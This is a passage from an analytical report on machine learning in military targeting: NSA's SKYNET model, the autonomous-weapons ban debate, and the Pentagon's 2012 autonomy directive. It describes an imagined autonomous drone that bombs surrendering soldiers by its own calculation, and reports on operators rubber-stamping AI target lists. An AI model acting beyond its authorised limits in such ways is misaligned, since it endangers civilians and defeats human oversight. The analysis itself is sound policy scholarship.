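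Zaidan could also have been a useful lead without belonging to any group. Letters recovered from bin Laden's house show that in 2010 he warned that somebody might hide a tracking chip in a journalist's belongings before a meeting, and that he named Zaidan in particular. Zaidan saw being watched as a harm in itself. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he called the monitoring of journalists "absolutely immoral and unethical". He also feared that someone else might kill him and let the United States take the blame.

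### The argument over the tests

In early 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published an article headlined "The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people". Its main expert source was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Ball said that there were very few known terrorists to train and test a model on, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment was "completely bullshit".

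The researchers avoided the most obvious version of this mistake by hiding each courier before trying to find it. However, they did not state whether the 100,000 ordinary phones in the test were separate from the ones they had used in training. A random forest will seldom flag a phone that was labelled as harmless in its training data, so reusing those phones would make the false alarm rate look too low.

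Ball was more measured when SC Magazine contacted him, saying that a random forest was a good algorithm but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate. This criticism would apply even if the researchers had kept their training and test phones apart. All seven pairs came from people working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and some may have travelled the same routes or worked together. Finding a hidden courier after studying his colleagues is easier than finding one from a network the NSA has never encountered. The seven were also couriers the NSA had managed to identify, and more careful ones might look quite different.

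The science writer Martin Robbins replied to Ars Technica in the Guardian. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that he questioned whether, and how, anyone had used SKYNET's results in deciding whom to attack. *Bureaucratic Agency* (Gerwitz, 2016) reports that he also considered the method fairly normal for sifting large amounts of data. He thought couriers were more likely to be leads than targets, and that the slides described an experiment rather than an operational system.

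He had good grounds for this. Killing a courier would normally end the trail to whoever sent him, and the researchers called their results "preliminary" and wrote that much remained to be done. But "experiment" may slightly understate a program that the NSA had run on the records of 55 million real phones. Ball's objections and Robbins's reply are mostly compatible, because the tests were too weak to justify relying on the scores, but nobody has shown that anyone relied on them to kill.

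### What analysts did with a flagged phone

The Intercept published a second NSA presentation on the same day, also titled *SKYNET* (2015), which describes the programme as a whole. The machine-learning models for couriers were one item in a long list, and much of the programme relied on questions that people had written by hand. Analysts could ask who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, who switched handsets often, or who received calls but never made any. They had based some of these questions on a courier route that, according to one slide, "the targets" had described.

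According to the presentation, analysts then had to check the results for common contacts, shared handsets and meetings, and for "sidekicks", pairs of phones that travelled together. One slide calls for a "human in the loop" to analyse the travel reports and "evaluate, add value, prioritize". The phrase means much less here than it does for a weapon, because the person in SKYNET's loop approved a line of inquiry. Someone else would have approved any attack, and might not have known how the inquiry had begun.

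Such checks help only to the extent that they add new information. An analyst who looked at a flagged phone's travel would see the same journeys that had produced the score and could easily count the same evidence twice, as the Patriot command centre may have done before Lieutenant White's death. Looking at the phone's contacts was a better check because the model had left out call chaining, but it would not have cleared a journalist.

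### SKYNET and the drone strikes

Neither presentation describes a drone strike or shows that the NSA passed SKYNET's scores to anyone who planned strikes. The courier model may never have contributed to a killing, but it could have, because an intelligence lead can pass through many people and the slides cover only the first of them. The slides also don't show what happened to the model after June 2012.

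Popular Science put the number of people killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, so the United States cannot have been attacking everyone the program would have flagged at the 0.18% rate.

Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in May 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and The Intercept reported that other leaked documents showed the United States identifying drone targets partly by their phones. Hayden's remark does not connect SKYNET to any strike, but it makes the suspicion of a connection understandable.

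Zaidan later joined a lawsuit against the US government, arguing that SKYNET's analysis had put him on a kill list. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed his part of the case. She accepted for the purposes of the ruling that he was on a SKYNET list, but considered it speculation that he was therefore on a kill list, because he had not alleged that the United States had attacked anyone on the SKYNET list.

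Just Security also thought it unlikely that officials chose targets based on such a program alone. If they had, the legal concerns would have been nearly the same as with an autonomous weapon, even with a human in the loop. Just Security thought it more likely that metadata was one of several sources. In that case, the law would treat a score much like a tip from an informant, who can also be wrong, and the legal issue would be how much weight people give it.

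The law is unsettled on how sure an attacker must be that a person is a lawful target. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Under the US Defense Department's law of war manual, this is not a legal obligation, and commanders should decide in good faith on the information they have. The ICRC takes a position between the two and calls for a careful assessment of whether there is enough evidence to justify an attack. A list that is 1% or even 4% correct seems too unreliable to be enough on any of these views. Even a correct match would not settle the matter because, as Just Security points out, belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

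Just Security was more worried about a gradual effect, in which an agency that spends heavily on finding suspects and very little on recognising civilians will tend to find suspects. SKYNET's researchers calculated how often their program flagged phones they assumed were harmless, but they did not build a way to recognise journalists.

### Signature strikes

The United States also attacked people without knowing who they were, choosing them because their behaviour matched a pattern associated with militants. Officials and critics called these attacks signature strikes. In an ordinary targeted killing, officials knew, or thought they knew, the target's name. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 413 drone strikes in Pakistan between June 2004 and February 2015, a total that includes both kinds.

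Like signature strikes, SKYNET inferred what someone was from how they behaved. This does not mean that software chose the people who died in those strikes, since a person watching drone video can also apply a pattern, as the Americans did with the convoy in Uruzgan. *Deadly Algorithms*, an article in Radical Philosophy, states that the strikes used data analytics to define what terrorist behaviour looked like. *Killer algorithms*, a Jordan Times opinion piece about a strike in Yemen, concludes that the people who fired "almost certainly" acted on software's recommendation. Both pieces are by critics of the strikes, and the second presents its conclusion as an inference. They also disagree about whether the practice had ended.

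With both a signature strike and a SKYNET score, a person must judge whether a pattern is good enough to act on, but the NSA analyst has more time to investigate. An analyst with a suspicious phone could spend weeks learning whose it was, and in Zaidan's case somebody linked the phone to a name and a profession. A crew carrying out a signature strike attacks before anyone has identified the target, and if the pattern is wrong, they may never find out.

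The public learned about SKYNET on 8 May 2015, when The Intercept published the slides, nearly three years after the experiment and a year after governments held their first UN talks on autonomous weapons. The talks concerned machines that could select a target and fire. SKYNET could do neither, so it would have fallen outside most of the proposed definitions, but it would have given the diplomats a real example, with error rates, of machine learning applied to suspected enemies.

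### Machine-nominated targets in 2026

Armed forces now use machine learning to nominate targets on a far larger scale. In the American Maven Smart System, image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite pictures. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says a user can then select the target, compare available weapons and order the strike from the same screen. The system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, although Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned that the exact extent of AI's role was unclear. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Newswav reported. In practice, approval in Maven means checking the computer's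 label, a step CSIS calls quick and straightforward, and then ordering the strike. SKYNET's closest successor is Lavender, which Israel reportedly used to rate people in Gaza as suspected militants. Just Security cites reports that its operators often treated the recommendations as though a person had already made the decision. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that such software made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. In September 2026 witnesses told the US Congress that human approval might not guarantee control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that three members of the House introduced a bill in July that would require commanders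 to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI.

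## "Losing Humanity": the 2012 call for a ban and the replies to it

With SKYNET, people made any decision to attack on the basis of a suspicious phone. Five months after the NSA's researchers wrote their slides, Human Rights Watch and a law clinic at Harvard published *Losing Humanity*, which called on governments to ban weapons that would attack without a human decision. Lawyers and roboticists soon replied that a ban would be premature or unnecessary, and might even harm the civilians the campaigners wanted to protect.

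### How the campaign began

The physicist Jürgen Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in September 2009. Their mission statement, quoted in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012), asked governments to discuss a prohibition because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

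For the next three years, few people other than specialists discussed the subject. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, complained that human rights and humanitarian organisations had left it "almost entirely unexamined". The British group Article 36 called for a ban in March 2012. *Losing Humanity* followed on 19 November, and Harvard Law School described it as the first major publication on these weapons by a non-governmental organisation. Its lead author, Bonnie Docherty, worked for both Human Rights Watch and the clinic. She wanted governments to act early because they would find the weapons harder to give up after investing in them.

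In April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its coordinator, Human Rights Watch, had just published a critical review of the Pentagon's new policy. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, quoted the coalition's demand for a ban on weapons able to "select and attack targets without any human intervention".

The campaigners wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons, which did not exist yet. Human Rights Watch cited forecasts that they were 20 to 30 years away, and its opponents mostly agreed that they were still in the future. Both sides therefore had to argue from existing weapons, the record of human soldiers and imagined cases.

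### Whether a machine could obey the law

The main legal argument in *Losing Humanity* is that machines cannot make the judgements about intentions and values that distinction and proportionality require. Human Rights Watch considered two ways roboticists hoped to overcome this limit: software that analyses a combat situation numerically, and "strong" AI that imitates human thought. It rejected both because it thought the machine would still lack human qualities that the law relies on.

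Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, replied in detail in February 2013. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt 2013), he accuses Human Rights Watch of confusing unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. Biological weapons are unlawful in themselves, so an army may not use them even against enemy soldiers. A rifle is lawful, although shooting a civilian with it is a crime. A weapon is unlawful in itself if, in the circumstances it is designed for, nobody can aim it at a military target or control its effects.

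Schmitt argues that, by that test, even a machine that could not tell a soldier from a civilian might be lawful. An army could send it against tanks in remote desert, or a navy could use it against warships far from any shipping route, as long as a short range or a programmed boundary kept it there. Using it on a road with civilian traffic would be unlawful. A machine designed to hunt fighters in cities would be unlawful in itself unless it could distinguish them from civilians.

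Schmitt is right about this, and the RAF's salvo against the tank park near Sebha came close to his desert example. Human Rights Watch went too far in claiming that fully autonomous weapons as a class could not comply with the law. But Schmitt's example also shows why someone might still want a treaty. He writes that the Scud missiles Iraq fired in 1991 were inaccurate but lawful, because Iraq could have used them against troops in open desert. Iraq repeatedly fired them towards cities. Those attacks were illegal, but the law did not prevent Iraq from having the missiles.

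Schmitt also points out that a weapon that could not meet the legal standards would already be unlawful without a new treaty. But states have sometimes banned a weapon because they did not trust each other to apply the general rules, as many did with anti-personnel mines in 1997.

Schmitt's answer on proportionality is more practical. American forces already have a procedure for estimating civilian casualties from a weapon's accuracy, its blast and the buildings near the target, and a machine could follow a similar one. He doubts that machines will soon be able to assess military advantage well, so he suggests that people decide in advance how much civilian harm would be acceptable for destroying, say, a tank. They would set the limit low, and the software could raise it for a concentration of tanks or for a tank heading towards the front.

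How well this works depends largely on how long the machine operates alone. Schmitt himself notes that destroying a command post is worth less once the enemy is close to defeat. A limit that a commander sets a minute before launch will probably still make sense when a missile like Brimstone arrives. If a machine patrols for a month, somebody has to keep revising the limit, which restores much of the human work the machine was supposed to save.

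Schmitt proposes to handle doubt in a similar way. Recognising a child would lower the estimated probability that the target was a fighter, and detecting a weapon would raise it. In Uruzgan, people used both cues and still reached the wrong conclusion. Better sensors might have shown that there were no weapons, but somebody would still have had to decide how much doubt should prevent an attack, which Schmitt considers the harder problem.

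Schmitt is most persuasive on precautions, a part of the law that he says *Losing Humanity* inexplicably left out. An attacker must choose the available weapon that will harm civilians least, provided it achieves the same military aim. So a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if one under human control would achieve that aim equally well, with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator. Schmitt's strongest objection to a ban rests on the same rule. If the autonomous weapon turned out to be the less harmful one, a ban would force commanders to use a weapon that harmed civilians more. He admits that nobody could yet say whether autonomous weapons would be less harmful.

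Schmitt argues that people are not a reliable safeguard. He cites the *Vincennes* and an incident over northern Iraq in 1994, when American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. These cases show that having a person in the loop is not enough, but they don't show how often machines make mistakes. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the first error came from the computer.

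### South Korea's sentry gun

*Losing Humanity* presented existing weapons as steps towards full autonomy, including a sentry gun that South Korea had placed on its border with the North. The SGR-1, made by Samsung Techwin, stood at a fixed post and had heat and motion sensors, a machine gun and a grenade launcher. Human Rights Watch reported that it could detect people about two miles away by day and about one mile at night. It alerted a command centre, where soldiers could communicate with the person and decide whether to fire.

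Sources disagree on whether the gun could also fire without a human command. *Losing Humanity* stated that it could not shoot unless a human told it to, but then quoted an engineering magazine, *IEEE Spectrum*, which had reported an automatic mode in which the robot could make the decision. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, published in 2014, mentions no automatic mode and states that the gun "requires a human to order it to fire". Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who opposed a ban, listed the gun as an example of autonomous weapons that were not yet in use but were "reportedly close at hand".

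These accounts may differ because some describe what the gun could do and others describe how South Korea used it. A gun that can already find and aim at a person needs little more than a software change to fire without an order, and an army can leave that function switched off. Outsiders could not inspect the software to check. Whether the gun counts as autonomous also depends on the definition. The Pentagon's 2012 definition covers a weapon that "can" select and engage targets once activated, so an unused automatic mode might be enough to qualify. Human Rights Watch classified weapons by whether they needed a human command, and by that test the gun, as South Korea reportedly used it, had a human in the loop.

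The border is also a useful test of Schmitt's argument. Few civilians enter the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, so a machine that could only detect people would make fewer mistakes there than in a town. But a North Korean soldier who comes to defect gives off the same heat as one who comes to attack, while the soldiers in the command centre could at least ask him what he wanted.

### Compassion and Arkin's "ethical governor"

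Human Rights Watch also argued that people who identify with someone else are reluctant to hurt them, which gives civilians some protection that the law does not. Robots would lack this reluctance, so a dictator could send them against a crowd without worrying that they would change sides. Schmitt replied that emotions have also led to terrible crimes, as in Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. His examples show that compassion often fails, but Human Rights Watch's argument depends only on compassion sometimes stopping people from harming civilians.

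The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might one day break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, and it does not kill out of fear or revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

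Arkin's proposal was an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It is a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. Its rules are hand-written logical statements, not patterns learned from examples. Before the governor considers an attack, a person must have authorised the robot to use lethal force on the mission, and the robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. The program then works in this order:

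1. It checks the constraints, which are prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it vetoes the attack.
2. It checks the obligations, which are orders to attack particular kinds of target. If none applies, the robot does not fire, even though firing would be lawful.
3. It estimates the damage from each available combination of weapon, aiming point and release position. It discards those that would cause too much civilian harm for a target of that military importance.
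4. If any acceptable option is left, it permits the attack and picks one that should destroy the target with the least harm. Otherwise it vetoes the attack.

In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone finds a group of enemy fighters in a cemetery. He based the scenario on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan in which American forces did not fire on suspected Taliban at a funeral. The drone has authority to use force, it has identified the fighters, and its orders oblige it to attack them. But one constraint protects cultural sites such as cemeteries, so the governor blocks the attack at the first step, however many fighters are there.

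Suppose the fighters then drive off and pass some houses (the numbers here are invented). The prohibition no longer applies but the obligation does, so the program moves on to the damage estimate. The limit for this target is one expected civilian death. A large bomb would kill an expected three civilians and a small missile 0.2, so the governor permits the missile. If the trucks stop beside a crowded clinic and the missile's estimate rises to two, neither weapon is within the limit and the governor vetoes the attack.

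The simulations showed that the program could follow its rules, but they supplied the facts it needed to apply them. The drone did not have to work out from a blurred picture that the people were fighters, or that the field was a cemetery. Arkin also did not test the program against an enemy trying to fool the sensors, or compare it with soldiers facing the same decisions. A governor given the drone crew's reports of military-aged males and weapons in Uruzgan might well have permitted that strike.

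Arkin had good evidence that soldiers behave badly but almost none that a robot would behave better. He did not ask armed forces to assume that it would, and he preferred a moratorium to a ban so that researchers could find out. His governor also does little to answer the objection about dictators. It would enforce whatever prohibitions its owner had written, and an owner who wanted to shoot protesters could delete the ones that forbade it.

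### Asaro's argument that a person must decide

Asaro's objection would stand even if Arkin's robots outperformed soldiers. Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. He thinks the law of war already presupposes a human decision, whatever the answer to the empirical question.

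Asaro's main example is a civilian who may be taking part in the fighting. ICRC guidance lists three conditions for treating such a person as a target. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. Someone who fires a gun to defend a family from looters may meet the first two conditions but not the last. Applying the guidance means interpreting a situation, unlike applying the rules of chess. In Asaro's view, proportionality also requires the attacker to think about the lives at stake, which a machine would not have done even if it reached the same answer.

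Asaro argues that military authority works the same way. A general can delegate a decision to a colonel, and the colonel to a captain, but each of them is a person who can answer for it. If software could recognise civilians better than soldiers do, Asaro would have soldiers use it for advice. He also argues that a person's presence isn't enough. Someone with little training who approves a list of targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton", so Asaro would also require time to think, adequate information and accountability. Article 36 expressed a similar idea the following year with the phrase "meaningful human control".

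Anderson and Waxman had anticipated this kind of objection. In a passage Asaro quotes, they call it difficult to address because it rests on a principle that "one either accepts or does not". Anderson described the disagreement similarly in April 2013 on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, after debating Asaro at Stanford. He wrote that much of it depended on whether it is always immoral for a machine to target a human being when no person is in or on the loop.

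Asaro answers that the principle is already in the law, so his opponents can't treat it as a private intuition. The evidence for this is mixed. Additional Protocol I seems to assume that people plan and decide on attacks, but Schmitt's commander, who sets the limits and sends the machine, also does both. The wording does not make clear whether someone must make a new decision about each person the machine kills. Landmines are an awkward precedent for Asaro. A mine kills whoever steps on it without anyone considering that person, yet states wrote separate treaties to restrict mines rather than treating them all as unlawful for that reason.

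Asaro's case is harder to answer as a moral argument, and neither Schmitt's desert tanks nor Arkin's simulations answer it. But if a machine acting alone killed fewer civilians than a soldier with the same machine as an adviser, Asaro would have to accept the extra deaths. He thinks the adviser would give most of the benefit, and that flying aircraft by remote control already removes many of the pressures that cause soldiers to make mistakes, though the drone crew in Nevada were in no danger when they misread the convoy in Uruzgan.

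### Sparrow and the responsibility gap

*Losing Humanity* asked who would be responsible if a fully autonomous weapon killed unlawfully, and considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot. Human Rights Watch thought it would be difficult and arguably unfair to hold any of the people liable, and impossible to punish the robot. Robert Sparrow had made nearly the same argument five years earlier. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks the reader to imagine an unmanned aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew what it was doing, and perhaps it had calculated that guarding the prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

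1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths, so it is wrong to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible.
2. A truly autonomous weapon acts for reasons of its own, which the people who built it and sent it into battle do not control.
3. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they did not control, which rules out the programmer and the commander.
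4. Responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.
5. Since nobody is left, using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow argues that respect for the enemy requires someone to be responsible for killing them. In his view, killing people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute a war crime without a suspect. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to a weapon that by its nature would make it normal for no one to be responsible for deaths.

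The programmers may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army has accepted the risk. If the machine learns from experience, blaming them for what it does later would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander seems easier to hold responsible, because an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow replies that a shell does not choose its target. If the machine really does, the commander's orders influence that choice but do not determine it.

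The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. An army could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow does not count this as punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that would move us to sympathy. A machine that could suffer like that would be a person in the moral sense, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would be no improvement. He compares the weapons he has in mind to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to take the blame.

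Sparrow's argument is weak when applied to real weapons because it assumes that the machine acts for reasons of its own. He is describing a machine with beliefs and values that it can revise, and he concedes that existing weapons are more like artillery. Human Rights Watch set a much lower standard, calling a weapon fully autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human involvement. A fairly simple machine could do that, and it is hard to see why its commander should escape blame.

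For such machines, Schmitt argues convincingly that someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for them. The same is true of an operator who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a place full of them, and of a superior who knew or should have known about the crimes and did nothing. None of them can use the weapon's unpredictability as a defence, because using an unpredictable weapon in a town is itself the offence.

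His answer does not cover the case where a weapon passes thorough tests, a commander uses it only where the tests allow, and it then kills a family for reasons nobody foresaw. Everyone involved may have acted reasonably. Human Rights Watch argued in 2014 that the law of command responsibility fits this case badly, because a commander can't prevent what he can't foresee and can't punish a machine afterwards. A civil suit might also fail, since American law generally protects defence contractors from claims over weapon design.

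This gap is real, but the human record that Human Rights Watch compared it with is also poor. Neither the Tornado shootdown nor the Uruzgan strike led to a trial. The inquiries into those deaths did provide an explanation. Investigators could ask the people involved why they had acted, and in the Tornado case they could read the criteria that had misled the crew. Finding such an error would be much harder with a learned classifier, which may contain no rule that an investigator can identify as the mistake. Machine learning could therefore widen the gap even in a weapon with nothing like the beliefs and values Sparrow described.

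Philosophers have suggested ways to close the responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already shares responsibility among many people and could do so for robots. Uruzgan is a discouraging precedent, because responsibility there was spread over a drone crew, a captain and several headquarters, and each could point to information that another had failed to pass on. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a sufficiently senior person accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the person has volunteered. The relatives would have someone to hold responsible, although a criminal court would normally still want proof that this person had done something wrong.

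States are easier to hold responsible than individuals. Reason magazine reported the law professor Duncan Hollis's argument that states and the people who represent them are supposed to answer for war crimes by the forces they command, and could answer for robots in the same way. Victims could then get compensation without anyone having to prove what a particular officer foresaw. This arrangement would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for the decision to kill.

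By 2026 the most pressing version of the problem involved weapons with a person in the loop. Sparrow had raised it in 2007 when he asked whether a pilot would still be responsible for attacking a target that a computer had wrongly labelled as hostile. The operators who reportedly deferred to Israel's Lavender system are in much the same position. If the US House bill of July 2026 became law, an investigator could ask whether a commander had checked the computer's target against a non-AI source, which is much easier to establish than what the commander should have foreseen. Such a rule would narrow the responsibility gap without a ban, but only for attacks that a person approves.

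### Anderson and Waxman's case for gradual rules

Anderson and Waxman began arguing against a ban before *Losing Humanity* appeared. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), they expected autonomous weapons to develop gradually, and thought the rules for them should too. They wanted the United States to take the lead before international opinion settled on either an unrealistic prohibition or "few or no constraints at all". According to Opinio Juris' *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they revised the essay the next year to address the ban campaign directly, with the subtitle "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can".

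Their moral argument resembles Schmitt's. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they wrote that automation might make war less harmful and that it would be "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knew the benefits. They did not want the United States to rush into building the weapons, and they thought the campaign's picture of robots chasing human enemies was cartoonish. Replying directly to Human Rights Watch on Lawfare, they agreed that highly automated weapons raised a legitimate concern about legal compliance, but called the report's conclusions sweeping and unwise.

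Asaro disputed the assumption that autonomous weapons were inevitable. He argued that inventors and armies make choices, and that a feasible technology may still fail or find no buyers. He also worried about development in small steps, because if each step looks acceptable, an army can end up with a machine that decides whom to kill without ever having chosen to build one. He thought a ban would set a limit on this development, even if it was imperfect. Treaties had not ended the use of landmines and cluster munitions, but they had made these weapons less profitable to produce and more embarrassing to use.

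The weapons of the period give some support to both sides. The US Army went from forbidding Patriot's automatic mode to making it the default, in steps that each had a sensible reason. Crews ended up with little chance to correct the system, which is what Asaro feared. With Brimstone in Afghanistan, existing rules of engagement were enough to keep a person choosing the targets, without a treaty. But the RAF kept the old radar-only missiles and used them in Libya.

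Asaro makes a ban sound easier to write than it would be. He was confident that negotiators could define autonomous weapons clearly and then argue over exceptions such as missile defence. But the Korean gun might or might not count as autonomous depending on a software setting, and Britain's definition of autonomy excluded every weapon it had. Anderson and Waxman's gradual approach avoids the need for a single definition, but it relies on self-restraint by the armed forces that want the weapons.

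One of the campaigners' assumptions has weakened over time. Human Rights Watch argued in 2014 that nobody could program a robot in advance for every situation it might meet, and Asaro expected machines to have only "highly limited capabilities for learning". Modern AI systems learn from examples and can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Basing a ban on what machines will never be able to do is therefore riskier than basing it on Asaro's claim about what they should not do, or on the difficulty of explaining a learned system's mistakes.

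Schmitt had predicted that states were unlikely to consider a ban seriously until they understood the weapons better. Human Rights Watch was still asking for a treaty 14 years after its first report. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published on 12 November, warned that governments would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" if they failed to act at a conference the following week.

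## The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons

On 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). No other country had such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The directive sorts weapons mainly by whether a human selects the target, and it requires the armed forces to get special approval for some of them. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to stay in the loop, though people have often described it in those terms.

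### Where the directive came from

Work on the directive must have started well before it was issued, though the timing made it look like an answer to the campaigners. It gives duties to offices across the department, including the testing director, the general counsel and the press office, and those offices could hardly have agreed on the wording in two days. Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon official, led the working group that wrote it.

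The armed forces had been getting conflicting messages about autonomy. In 2009 the Air Force said that letting machines make lethal decisions would depend on leaders settling the legal and ethical questions. Three years later, no department-wide policy had settled them, so engineers had no rule to consult if they wanted to build a weapon that chose its own targets. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the Defense Science Board had meanwhile urged the Pentagon to use autonomy more aggressively.

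The directive has a fairly technical purpose, which is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that cause "unintended engagements", meaning attacks that harm people or objects the operators did not intend to target. Its list of possible causes includes human error, malfunctions, lost communications, decoys, and poor interaction between people and machines. Several of these had contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

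### The definitions

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by a human operator". This includes human-supervised weapons, which have an operator on the loop who can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" but doesn't have to approve it first. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, left supervised missile defences out of the category it wanted to ban.

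The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. It defines target selection as the decision to attack a particular target or group of targets. Finding, identifying, following and aiming at a truck therefore do not count as selecting it.

The directive's two main definitions use different criteria, capability for autonomous weapons and intended use for semi-autonomous ones. A missile that can find a ship by itself, but that the Navy intends to fire only at ships an officer has picked, seems to meet both.

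The directive's classification of a weapon does not depend on whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or trained it on examples. The 2012 text mentions neither artificial intelligence nor machine learning, and its testing rules suit hand-written software better. After any change to the software, testers must look for new "operating states" and for changes in how the system moves between states. But a retrained classifier might start to confuse buses with trucks without any change in the weapon's states or the transitions between them.

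### Permitted uses and special approval

Under the directive, semi-autonomous weapons can go through the Pentagon's ordinary procurement process, whether they are lethal or not and whether they fire at objects or people. If a weapon on an unmanned vehicle or aircraft loses its radio link, however, it must not start attacking targets that no authorised person has selected.

Supervised autonomous weapons can go through the ordinary approval process only if they defend a manned base, ship, vehicle or aircraft from attacks that are too fast or too numerous for operators to handle, and they may not select humans as targets. Unsupervised autonomous weapons can go through that process only if they use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar.

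The under secretaries of defense for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve any other use before formal development starts and again before troops receive the weapon. Before development, they check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. The weapon must be able to finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. Before fielding, the officials need a full legal review, results from realistic tests that include enemy interference, and proof that operators are properly trained and can understand the controls.

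The three officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive these requirements, apart from the legal review, in cases of "urgent military operational need". The directive does not define that phrase.

The restriction on selecting humans as targets applies only to the permission for supervised defences. It does not ban autonomous weapons designed to shoot people, but these need the three officials' approval.

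The directive exempts some weapons entirely, including cyber weapons, mines, and munitions that an operator steers by hand or with a laser. Like autonomous weapons, mines attack without a further human decision, but treaties and other policies already covered them.

### Sorting four weapons

A missile-defence battery like Patriot guarding an air base is a semi-autonomous weapon while its crew has to order each launch. When the crew switches it to automatic, it becomes a supervised autonomous weapon, and the defensive permission covers it as long as people live on the base and the crew can call off an attack. The restriction on human targets gives little protection to pilots. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) explains that the permission covers objects such as aircraft and vehicles, and a warplane is an object even with someone inside. The restriction would not have protected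 the three airmen whom Patriots killed in 2003.

A fire-and-forget missile homes in on its target after the crew has stopped guiding it. The directive classes it as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's field of view, or "acquisition basket", when the seeker switches on. The same missile's class can therefore depend on how it is used. A pilot who fires at one tank on an empty road has selected the target, but if the pilot sends the missile to search a district for any tank, the missile selects the target, and the flight is too short for anyone to supervise it. Britain's Brimstone can be used in both ways, though the American directive did not apply to the RAF.

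A weapon whose software identifies targets and ranks them for an operator still counts as semi-autonomous. The directive lets the machine acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, prioritize selected targets, time the shot, and guide the weapon in its final approach. A person must decide which targets to select, but the directive sets no minimum time for that decision and does not require the operator to look at anything except the computer's evidence. A weapon whose software found fifty men, labelled them all as fighters and offered them to a soldier one at a time would need ordinary testing and a legal review, but not the special review. The directive did not cover the NSA's SKYNET, which was not part of any weapon.

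The directive's largest gap is probably that it classifies a weapon by who makes the final choice, even if software has largely shaped that choice. In Uruzgan, the descriptions that reached the captain had largely shaped his decision before he made it. If software had supplied those descriptions, the weapon would still have counted as semi-autonomous under the directive because the captain made the final choice.

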